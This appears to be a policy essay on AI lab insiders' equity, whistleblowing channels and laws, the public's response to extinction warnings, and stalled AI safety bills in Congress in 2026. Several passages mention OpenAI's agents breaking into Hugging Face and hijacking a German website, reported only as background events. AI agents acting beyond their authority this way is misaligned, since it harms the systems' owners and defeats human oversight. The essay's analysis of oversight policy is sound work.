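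But 2% of a $60 trillion stock market is $1.2 trillion, far more than AI researchers own. Anthropic's employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock to charity, according to Canelakes. If people with $23 billion between them shunned every AI company instead, the same data centre would cost about $56,000 more a year, which is less than one engineer's salary.

| Who refuses to hold the shares | Share of investors' wealth | Rise in cost of capital (basis points) |
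|---|---|---|
| US ethical funds, shunning 27% of the market | 2% | 0.44 |
| The same, at the industry's highest estimate | 33% | 10.6 |
| Investors shunning AI companies (invented case) | 2% | about 3 |
| People with $23 billion shunning AI companies (invented case) | 0.04% | about 0.06 |

The model applies to shares that trade publicly among many buyers. A private lab that depends on a few large investors could be hurt if several of them refused to join a funding round, but an employee who sells existing shares does not have that power.

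A company's share price does matter when it sells new shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its November listing at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, so a price one dollar lower would have cost it $980 million. A warning that scared investors in the weeks before the listing could have done far more damage than any number of researchers selling their shares. Yet Anthropic priced its shares above the $70 to $78 range it had advertised, two months after the head of its alignment science team said AI could kill all humans. The warning clearly didn't put investors off, though the price might have been higher without it.

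### Keeping the shares and voting them

Shareholders who sell also give up their votes, usually to someone who cares less about the harm the company does. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares divestment with voting, which Hirschman called exit and voice, in a model where a company can pay to stop harming the public.

Voting does surprisingly well in their model because each voter has so little to lose. Suppose a company could prevent $10 billion of harm by spending $1 billion. A shareholder who owns a ten-millionth of the company would lose $100, while society would gain $9 billion on balance. If that shareholder cares about a stranger's dollar even a millionth as much as their own, the gain is worth $9,000 to them and they vote for the spending. So if most shareholders are even slightly public-spirited, the vote produces the best result for society.

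Selling shares usually achieves less than keeping them and voting for change, and it costs the investor more. In Broccardo and colleagues' model of polluting companies, purely selfish investors undo part of the effect by buying the shares at a discount. Nobody sells unless the most public-spirited investors would pay most of the cost of the clean-up themselves. Selling can also do harm, by pushing companies into a clean-up that costs more than the damage it prevents. It works better than voting only when most shareholders are purely selfish, so a vote for the clean-up would fail anyway.

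A frontier lab meets few of the model's conditions, so this is a weaker reason for worried researchers to keep their shares than it looks. The model assumes that shareholders have a binding vote. At Anthropic, one special share gives the co-founders just over half the votes on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the board through its own class of share and would keep that control even if it sold its 26% stake, according to Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

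The model also assumes that voters have diversified investments, so no single decision costs them much. An employee of an AI lab may have nearly all their savings in that one company. If a pause cut the company's value by a fifth, it would cost someone with $15 million in shares $3 million, and they would need to be far more than slightly public-spirited to vote for it.

Finally, Broccardo and colleagues assume that everyone knows how large the harm is. But shareholders in an AI company disagree about whether it is nothing or the death of everyone alive, and a vote among them would mostly reflect that disagreement. A researcher's shares are therefore of very little use as votes and much more useful as money.

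### Selling the shares to pay for safety research

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, whose chief scientist spent six days on site with two researchers from the evaluation group METR. Redwood had received a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, where Joe Carlsmith used to work. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) uses the case to show how much outside scrutiny of AI depends on donors.

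A researcher who refuses shares has none to donate to safety research. Donating them makes an especially large difference at Anthropic, which matches longer-serving employees' donated shares three for one, so a gift of $2 million becomes $8 million. Five such employees could pay for a grant bigger than Redwood's if they could direct all of the money to safety research.

An irrevocable gift of shares also sends almost the same signal as refusing them, since the donor is poorer by the same amount, apart from any tax relief. Donating vested shares therefore looks better on nearly every count than refusing them. But a researcher has to stay at the company to earn unvested shares, and can always use the prospect of donating the next grant as an excuse to stay longer.

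Companies can also make it hard for staff to donate their shares. Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that OpenAI did not let staff give their equity to charity for years, and allowed it only in November 2025 after mounting frustration among current and former employees.

A more serious objection is that such gifts can make the recipients depend on AI share prices. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth each year would add about $37 billion to American giving. Almost all of that wealth is AI stock, so a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems along with the rest of the giving. Safety groups that expect these gifts also acquire an interest in high AI valuations, and the students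 in the motorcycle case show how little money it takes to bias a judgement. A donor can reduce the problem by selling the shares first and giving cash, or by choosing a charity that will sell them at once, although neither is possible during a lockup.

### What the founders' pledges change

Anthropic's seven co-founders have gone further than most employees could, at least on paper, by each pledging to give away 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their shares at about $99 billion at the latest private price when the company filed for its listing in October, which made the pledge worth nearly $80 billion. At the listing price a few weeks later, the Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion, although the founders had not promised any more shares.

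Critics can fairly object that the pledge still leaves Anthropic's co-founders with a strong reason to want a higher share price. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each holds about 240 million shares. After giving away 80%, each would keep about 48 million, worth about $4 billion at the listing price, and would still gain about $48 million for every dollar the share price rose.

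It would also add $192 million to what each could give away, and this may matter more. It is hard to think of anything a person could do with $8 billion but not with $4 billion, so greed was probably a weak motive for the founders even before the pledge. But a founder who hopes to cure diseases with the money now has an unselfish reason to keep the company growing. The pledge changes who benefits from a rising share price, but everyone involved still wants the price to rise.

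Anthropic's own giving is also tied to the company's value. It put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, and Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The next addition would come at about $124.50 a share.

The founders' pledge is a weak signal of sincerity for now, because it has cost them nothing. Anthropic's filing describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates, amounts or recipients. A founder who planned to keep everything could have made the same promise, at the risk of some embarrassment later. But the founders' lockup can last until November 2027, so it is too early to blame them for not handing over the shares.

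Once it ends, they could make the pledge mean much more by irrevocably transferring the shares to charities that sell them on a fixed schedule, whatever the price. The size of their gifts would then no longer depend on Anthropic's later success. They would lose no power, since their control comes from the special share, not the shares they have promised to give away.

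## Do public posts work, or should insiders take evidence to governments?

An insider who can show that a particular model is dangerous, or that a company has broken a rule, should usually take the evidence to an official who can act on it. A public post makes more sense when the worry is about the direction of the whole industry, because there may be no document that proves it. Jacob Coxon had a worry of this kind, and several journalists criticised him for posting it without proof.

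### The case against vague warnings

Forlini thought Coxon's post was more likely to cause anxiety than change. In it, Coxon named no project to shut down and no executive who should resign, included no emails or screenshots of leaders dismissing a warning sign, and proposed no law. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected the alarm to produce "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, since he had revealed nothing new about their practices.

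Coxon reported that senior colleagues were more frightened in private than in public, but an official can't do much with that. A regulator can investigate a company over a specific act, such as hiding a test result, but not over a general accusation like "gambling with our lives".

However, Coxon was objecting to something the companies barely hide. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they are automating AI research, and Evan Hubinger has said publicly that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A leaked email would add little to that. Coxon objects to what AI companies are allowed to do, so the objection doesn't depend on proof that any of them was negligent.

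Insiders are also limited in what they can show, because lab employees sign confidentiality agreements and much of what they know about training consists of trade secrets. American law lets people disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect someone who posts them on X. If Coxon had posted the screenshots Forlini wanted, his former employers could have sued him.

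But secrecy doesn't excuse leaving out a remedy, because an insider can propose a law without revealing secrets. This is the strongest part of the criticism. Coxon mainly urged other lab researchers to "call for different conditions".

The post had more effect on those researchers than on officials. Hubinger and Samuel Marks quickly backed it in public, so colleagues who had kept similar fears to themselves learned that two senior people shared them. Forlini accepted that this was worthwhile, and suggested that the post's lack of detail might even help by setting an easier precedent for people who didn't want the burden of proving anything. Lorenz worried about terrible policy, but the main result within a month was a voluntary accord with no penalties, a weak response rather than a panicked one.

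### Six places to take a concern

| Route | What the recipient can do | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal safety team | Examine all the evidence and fix the problem or delay a release, sometimes the same day | The company ignores the complaint or punishes the person who made it |
| Board | Overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Directors rely on executives for information and may share their financial interests |
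| Regulator | Demand documents in confidence and penalise violations | The danger may be legal, and investigations are slow |
| Legislator | Question executives in public and propose a law | Most bills fail, and the issue can become partisan |
| Journalist | Check documents, protect the source's name and embarrass the company | The source may break a confidentiality agreement, and the company can refuse to change |
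| Public post | Colleagues can endorse it and voters can press officials | The author has little legal protection and usually has to give up anonymity to be believed |

Colleagues and directors can act fastest, but they have the most to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can most of her former colleagues, who now have to decide whether to raise their own concerns.

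Employees who bypass their managers and complain to the board also take risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this and later cited the memo when it fired him. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Even a board that agrees with a complaint may not be able to do much, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023 when they fired Sam Altman and he returned within days.

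Private warnings to the American government have worked better than public ones, at least for some people. Dario Amodei told officials about Mythos in April 2026, and Amazon's Andy Jassy told them about a flaw in Fable's safeguards in June. Both were chief executives with a specific product to discuss. A researcher who calls the White House is unlikely to get through.

A researcher might take evidence to the federal centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has the right expertise, but it can't punish a company and may not be very independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials, who belong to the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Evidence sent there could therefore reach an administration that is negotiating with the researcher's employer.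 According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress had three serious bills before it in December 2026 that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

Journalists can't block a company's actions, but they can quickly pressure it to change its behaviour. OpenAI began dropping its non-disparagement agreements within days of Vox's first story about them. That story had two advantages over Coxon's post: it described a specific contract, and the company could fix the problem by cancelling it.

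A specific complaint doesn't always lead to action. In 2025 TIME reported that Google DeepMind had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release, which campaigners considered a broken safety commitment. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, more than 60 British politicians signed an open letter about it, and several later spoke in a parliamentary debate. This response was more organised than most warnings get, but it didn't go beyond attention.

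### Dangerous but legal

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that their contracts stopped them from speaking openly about the dangers they saw, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because those dangers were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

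- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested shares because of it
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

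OpenAI had already dropped most of its non-disparagement agreements by then, so the letter didn't cause that. It probably had more effect on legislators. The next month, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley took up their complaint and introduced a federal bill the following year. California included whistleblower protections in SB 53. The boldest of the letter's four requests was to protect people who give confidential information to the public, and neither the bill nor SB 53 does that.

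The gap in whistleblower protection that the letter's signatories described remains. The United States has no general whistleblower law. One federal statute protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Workers at private companies are protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only violations of the law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee from being fired.

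Anthropic's stock market listing gave its staff another legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders, so an Anthropic researcher who believes the company is lying to investors about its safety tests can now use it. The law is less useful to someone who thinks the company might cause human extinction, because Anthropic disclosed that risk to investors before it sold the shares.

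#### California and the EU

California's SB 53 protects employees who report some dangers even when no other law has been broken. Since January 2026, a frontier developer in the state may not punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

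California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Hubinger would probably qualify as head of alignment science, but Coxon probably wouldn't have, because he worked on training models. Employees who don't qualify can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report that a company has broken SB 53.

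Sayidali and colleagues also object to the law's high threshold for a catastrophe, which could leave out someone who reports a smaller danger. A warning about human extinction would meet that threshold. The word "specific" is more likely to be a problem, because a researcher who fears superintelligence in general may not be able to say which system would cause the harm, or how.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025. Because the Act includes a duty to reduce systemic risks, a dangerous practice is more likely to be illegal in the EU than in the United States, and the Commission can demand documents and impose fines. EU whistleblower law also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. However,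 it offers little protection to researchers fired in the United States.

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley's bill, S. 1792, would close much of the gap in American whistleblower protection. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who tell a manager, a regulator or any member of Congress about what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement against them for doing so, and an employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay.

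Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but found several weaknesses. The bill protects people who report a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", but doesn't define an appropriate response. This could be a serious problem for the insiders who warned in September. Anthropic employs many alignment researchers and publishes their work, so it could argue that it was already responding appropriately, even if its head of alignment science thought the response was inadequate.

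The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators who test models. Staff at a nonprofit evaluator work for the nonprofit rather than the lab, so they may have no protection if the lab retaliates.

The compensation may also be too small, because the bill does not explicitly include shares in back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for a year would be about $557,000, the same amount the engineer would have earned by keeping quiet.

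The bill's whistleblower protections will not apply until it becomes law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

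### Which warnings move the public

A post can also work by getting the public to pressure officials, but a warning about extinction may be a poor way to do this. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a preregistered trial, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. They randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction, the lowest of all.

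The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers set the most effective topic at 100 and measured the others against it. A score of 14 therefore probably doesn't mean that 14% of people acted, and more than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A scale like this can make small differences look large. The group's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described eight groups of readers. If the trial kept to that plan, about 430 people read each message, and petition-signing rates for two messages would need to differ by about six percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

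The proposal warned that messages that work in an experiment might not mobilise people in real life. The trial also came four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, when loss of control was still hypothetical. Even so, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) found much the same in a test with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children moved people most, and those about existential risk least. A story in which everyone dies leaves readers with nobody to rescue, and the paper suggests that people also avoid thinking about death and find exponential change hard to imagine.

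In early 2026, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was cancelled. Local decision-makers had the power to stop that project, but no town council can stop superintelligence. Campaigners sometimes compare the petition with a protest from around the same time, when PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, held its largest protest so far in London and about 300 people came. The two numbers are a poor comparison because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest takes most of a day. A closer match for the petition is the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures.

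People can also change their minds about extinction without doing anything about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. Afterwards, 96% said the risk should be a global priority. But people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% shows, and the survey didn't measure whether they acted afterwards.

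A post can reach a huge audience without leading many people to act. Stefan Leach and colleagues studied 24,785 petitions on Change.org and the posts on X that shared them. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that outraged language helped posts spread but didn't always bring in signatures. Social Change Lab, by contrast, found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Both findings can be true, since many people may enjoy sharing an angry post without feeling angry enough to do more.

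Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a separate worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In their experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about ordinary readers but weaker evidence about legislators, who can worry about both problems and still only have time to legislate on one.

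The extinction message may work if it comes after other messages. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found that one sequence worked with both sides. It began with current problems such as jobs and data centres, then covered the Hugging Face break-in, and then turned to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how large the effect is, but the result fits the other studies.

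The argument about extinction also seems easier to make to politicians in private than to the public. ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, largely through individual briefings. Eleven MPs then sponsored an amendment on AI emergencies that named superintelligence as a national security threat. Parliament had not yet considered the amendment when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* was written.

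### Which route fits which evidence

Proof that a company has broken the law, or its own published safety framework, should go to a regulator. In California that means the attorney general, who can seek penalties under SB 53 when a company violates its framework. Posting the evidence publicly would reach more people, but the insider would lose the legal protection for reporting to a regulator, and the post would warn the company before investigators could ask for its records.

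A dangerous flaw in a particular model should go to the company first if there is time, since its engineers can confirm the problem and stop a release without anyone's permission. If managers ignore it, the insider can give an official a precise report. The government has acted within a day on a report like this from Amazon's chief executive, but it has not shown that it would do the same for someone less important.

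A regulator may have no case when a company breaks a promise that was not legally binding. Journalists and legislators are more useful here, because they can embarrass the company without proving that it did anything illegal. A contract, an email or a test record makes this much easier.

No agency is responsible for handling a warning that the whole industry is heading for disaster, and an insider who believes this may have no evidence beyond years of experience and what colleagues say in private. A public statement is a reasonable choice in that case. It is more useful if several people sign it, ask for a particular law, and offer to brief the legislators who would have to write it.

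An insider can use more than one of these routes, but anyone with specific evidence should talk to a lawyer and report it before posting publicly. Someone who resigns in public loses access to the company's documents that day and can hardly report anonymously afterwards.

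## Why do lawmakers rarely turn alarm into binding rules?

Congress reacted to Jacob Coxon's resignation within days, but three months later it had not passed an AI safety law. By 11 September 2026, dozens of its 535 members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). By early December, members had written three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had reached a vote.

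One reason is that some political leaders don't believe the warnings. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said such fears were overstated. But lawmakers who took the warnings seriously couldn't agree on a remedy. They disagreed most about whether a federal law should override state laws on the same subject (known as preemption), and they had only a few weeks before an election to settle it.

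### Nineteen days in September

Two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. The next day, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported disagreement over how far the bill should go.

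*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on what negotiators wanted in a bill that senators had not released. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups thought the talks risked letting the industry police itself. Although the bill could block models, its text hadn't been published, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard it would be to use that power. They did know what the state laws already required.

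Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she opposed a light-touch bill and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Thune told reporters on 15 September that he would see "if it gets any traction".

On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He said he was frustrated and that the committee could now take up the bill only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress. Cruz also blocked a separate bill for an AI safety board that day. Trump and six companies signed their voluntary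 accord on the same date, so Republicans who wanted to show voters some progress on AI no longer needed a law.

Most bills would have run out of time anyway. When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House had four working days left before the election. Irwin had counted three weeks for the Senate, and noted that Congress was also dealing with a budget, a war with Iran and several ethics scandals. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, who listed the unfinished business and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Twenty representatives had asked Johnson for open hearings on AI after the Hugging Face break-in, without success.

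Johnson made time for one AI issue, a narrow bill about data centres. By late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on AI's effect on household electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act when officials recognise a problem, a worked-out remedy is ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. These openings, which he called policy windows, close quickly. In September 2026 Congress was aware of the problem, but it had several competing remedies and almost no time. Solender described lawmakers as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

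Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the fact, since anyone can say a bill didn't pass because the policy window was closed. But it also predicts that, if the lack of an agreed remedy was a real obstacle, the detailed bills written since September should make it easier to act when the next window opens.

### What the bills would do

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
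|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce draft | Thune, Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models, while overriding state laws | Stalled, text unpublished when talks stopped |
| AI risk evaluation bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | An Energy Department programme to test advanced AI | Introduced, no vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | Introduced, no vote |
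| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A working shutdown mechanism in powerful models | Introduced, no vote |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Outside evaluation, with power to block dangerous models | Published, no vote |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Federal approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government testing inside companies, binding standards and possible limits on the pace of progress | Discussion draft |

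Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bill ready long before September. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced systems and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they asked congressional leaders for a vote. They argued that the summer's break-ins had removed any doubt about the damage AI agents could do.

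A shutdown switch was the most popular idea, but its supporters disagreed about who should control it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Office of Representative Lieu says it would also make companies report incidents and preserve records so investigators could find out what went wrong. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control the switch. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that he planned to seek unanimous consent for his bill, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He thought any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

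An off switch is appealing because hardly anybody wants a model that its owner can't turn off. But the switch is useless until someone notices that the model is misbehaving, and OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website months before the public heard about it.

The Office of Representative Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to "Pacing the Frontier", the July warning letter from employees of the leading labs. The bill would direct the federal centre that tests AI models to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. This is a much smaller step than the employees requested, because they wanted tools for slowing AI research down and the bill would only help officials monitor its progress.

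The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further than anything else before Congress. In October Hashim and Irwin called it radical but said it was gaining support.

#### The three bills of December

Hashim and colleagues thought the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills showed how far Congress had moved from vague statements to real legislation. All three rely on a new Commerce Department regulator but would give it very different powers.

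Under Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a company could not release an advanced model until the government licensed it. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Reviews just before release would miss incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people or companies. The federal testing centre could limit how fast a company's capabilities grew, or require people to keep meaningful control over the research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

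In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Delay is the bill's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, which would be quick, those measures would start in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office.

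### The argument over state laws

Companies want preemption because a developer sells the same model in every state, and fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Republicans in Congress tried to solve this in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. When it looked as if the provision might break the Senate's budget rules, the Commerce Committee made compliance a condition of certain broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

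That moratorium offered almost nothing in exchange for the state laws, but the bills of 2026 offered more. One was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Bullock thought it was the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far but would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws.

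In July they introduced its core as the first FRONTIER Act. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent assessment, and states could not regulate AI development for three years. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Representative Trahan, defined catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53.

Many Democrats treated FRONTIER as a nonstarter because of preemption. Beyer and Jacobs said they disliked it for that reason. On 16 September more than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), also asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

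Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it also no longer has Obernolte's name on it, though Trahan says they are still talking. All three December bills leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable, but the change is on the Democratic side. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who opposes heavy regulation, said in October that there would be no national framework unless Cantwell got serious about preempting state laws.

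He may be right. Preemption was the main thing Democrats could offer Republicans and companies in return for binding rules, and a bill without it gives both much less reason to agree. A reasonable compromise would override state laws only on subjects where the federal rule is at least as strict, but each side would have to trust the other's judgement of what counts as strict.

### When companies ask for regulation

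In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few companies often defeat a much larger public. Each member of a small group has good reason to fight a rule that would cost the group a lot, while most people leave the work of supporting it to others because it would help each of them only a little.

Even when a threat is to everyone's life, each person has little to gain personally from lobbying against it. Suppose a rule would cut every American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Someone who values their own life at $10 million should value that reduction at $100,000. But if a day of lobbying raises the rule's chance of passing by only one in ten million, that day is worth one cent to them. A lab that would lose $5 billion under the rule can spend $10 million on lobbyists, and if they lower the rule's chance of passing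 by one percentage point, the lab saves an expected $50 million.

The figures are invented, but they show that even a terrifying danger gives a selfish voter little reason to lobby. Someone who cares about strangers has much more reason, because the same day of lobbying is worth a cent to each of about 340 million people, or $3.4 million in all. This helps explain why AI safety groups depend so much on committed activists and a few large donors.

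Campaign money in the 2026 midterms looked roughly as Olson would expect. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These early sums leave out other donors and don't show what each side eventually spent. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 election to far exceed that of the midterms.

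Olson's theory fits the rest of the case less well, because several industry leaders were asking for restraint. According to Stanciuc, Dario Amodei said in September that the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press he had "never had an industry or a CEO ask for regulation" in this way.

The companies wanted different regulation, though. OpenAI was the Senate talks' biggest supporter, while Anthropic was sceptical. A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it weaker than the first FRONTIER Act:

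- Outside evaluators could certify themselves, so companies could shop around for the easiest one.
- To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'.
- The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead.
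- States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the department could never set safety standards of its own.

The draft did have better rules than FRONTIER on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthropic also had good reason to want a judge involved, because officials had forced two of its models offline in June without explaining why. When safety advocates attacked the draft, the company's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

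A legislator who asked the frontier labs what to do would have received at least two incompatible answers. Such disagreement gives anyone who would rather wait an excuse. Johnson took the companies' calls to slow down as a reason for Congress to stay out: "If they want to slow it down, they should." Amodei and Altman might reply that they called for a slowdown because neither can risk stopping alone.

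### Waiting for a disaster

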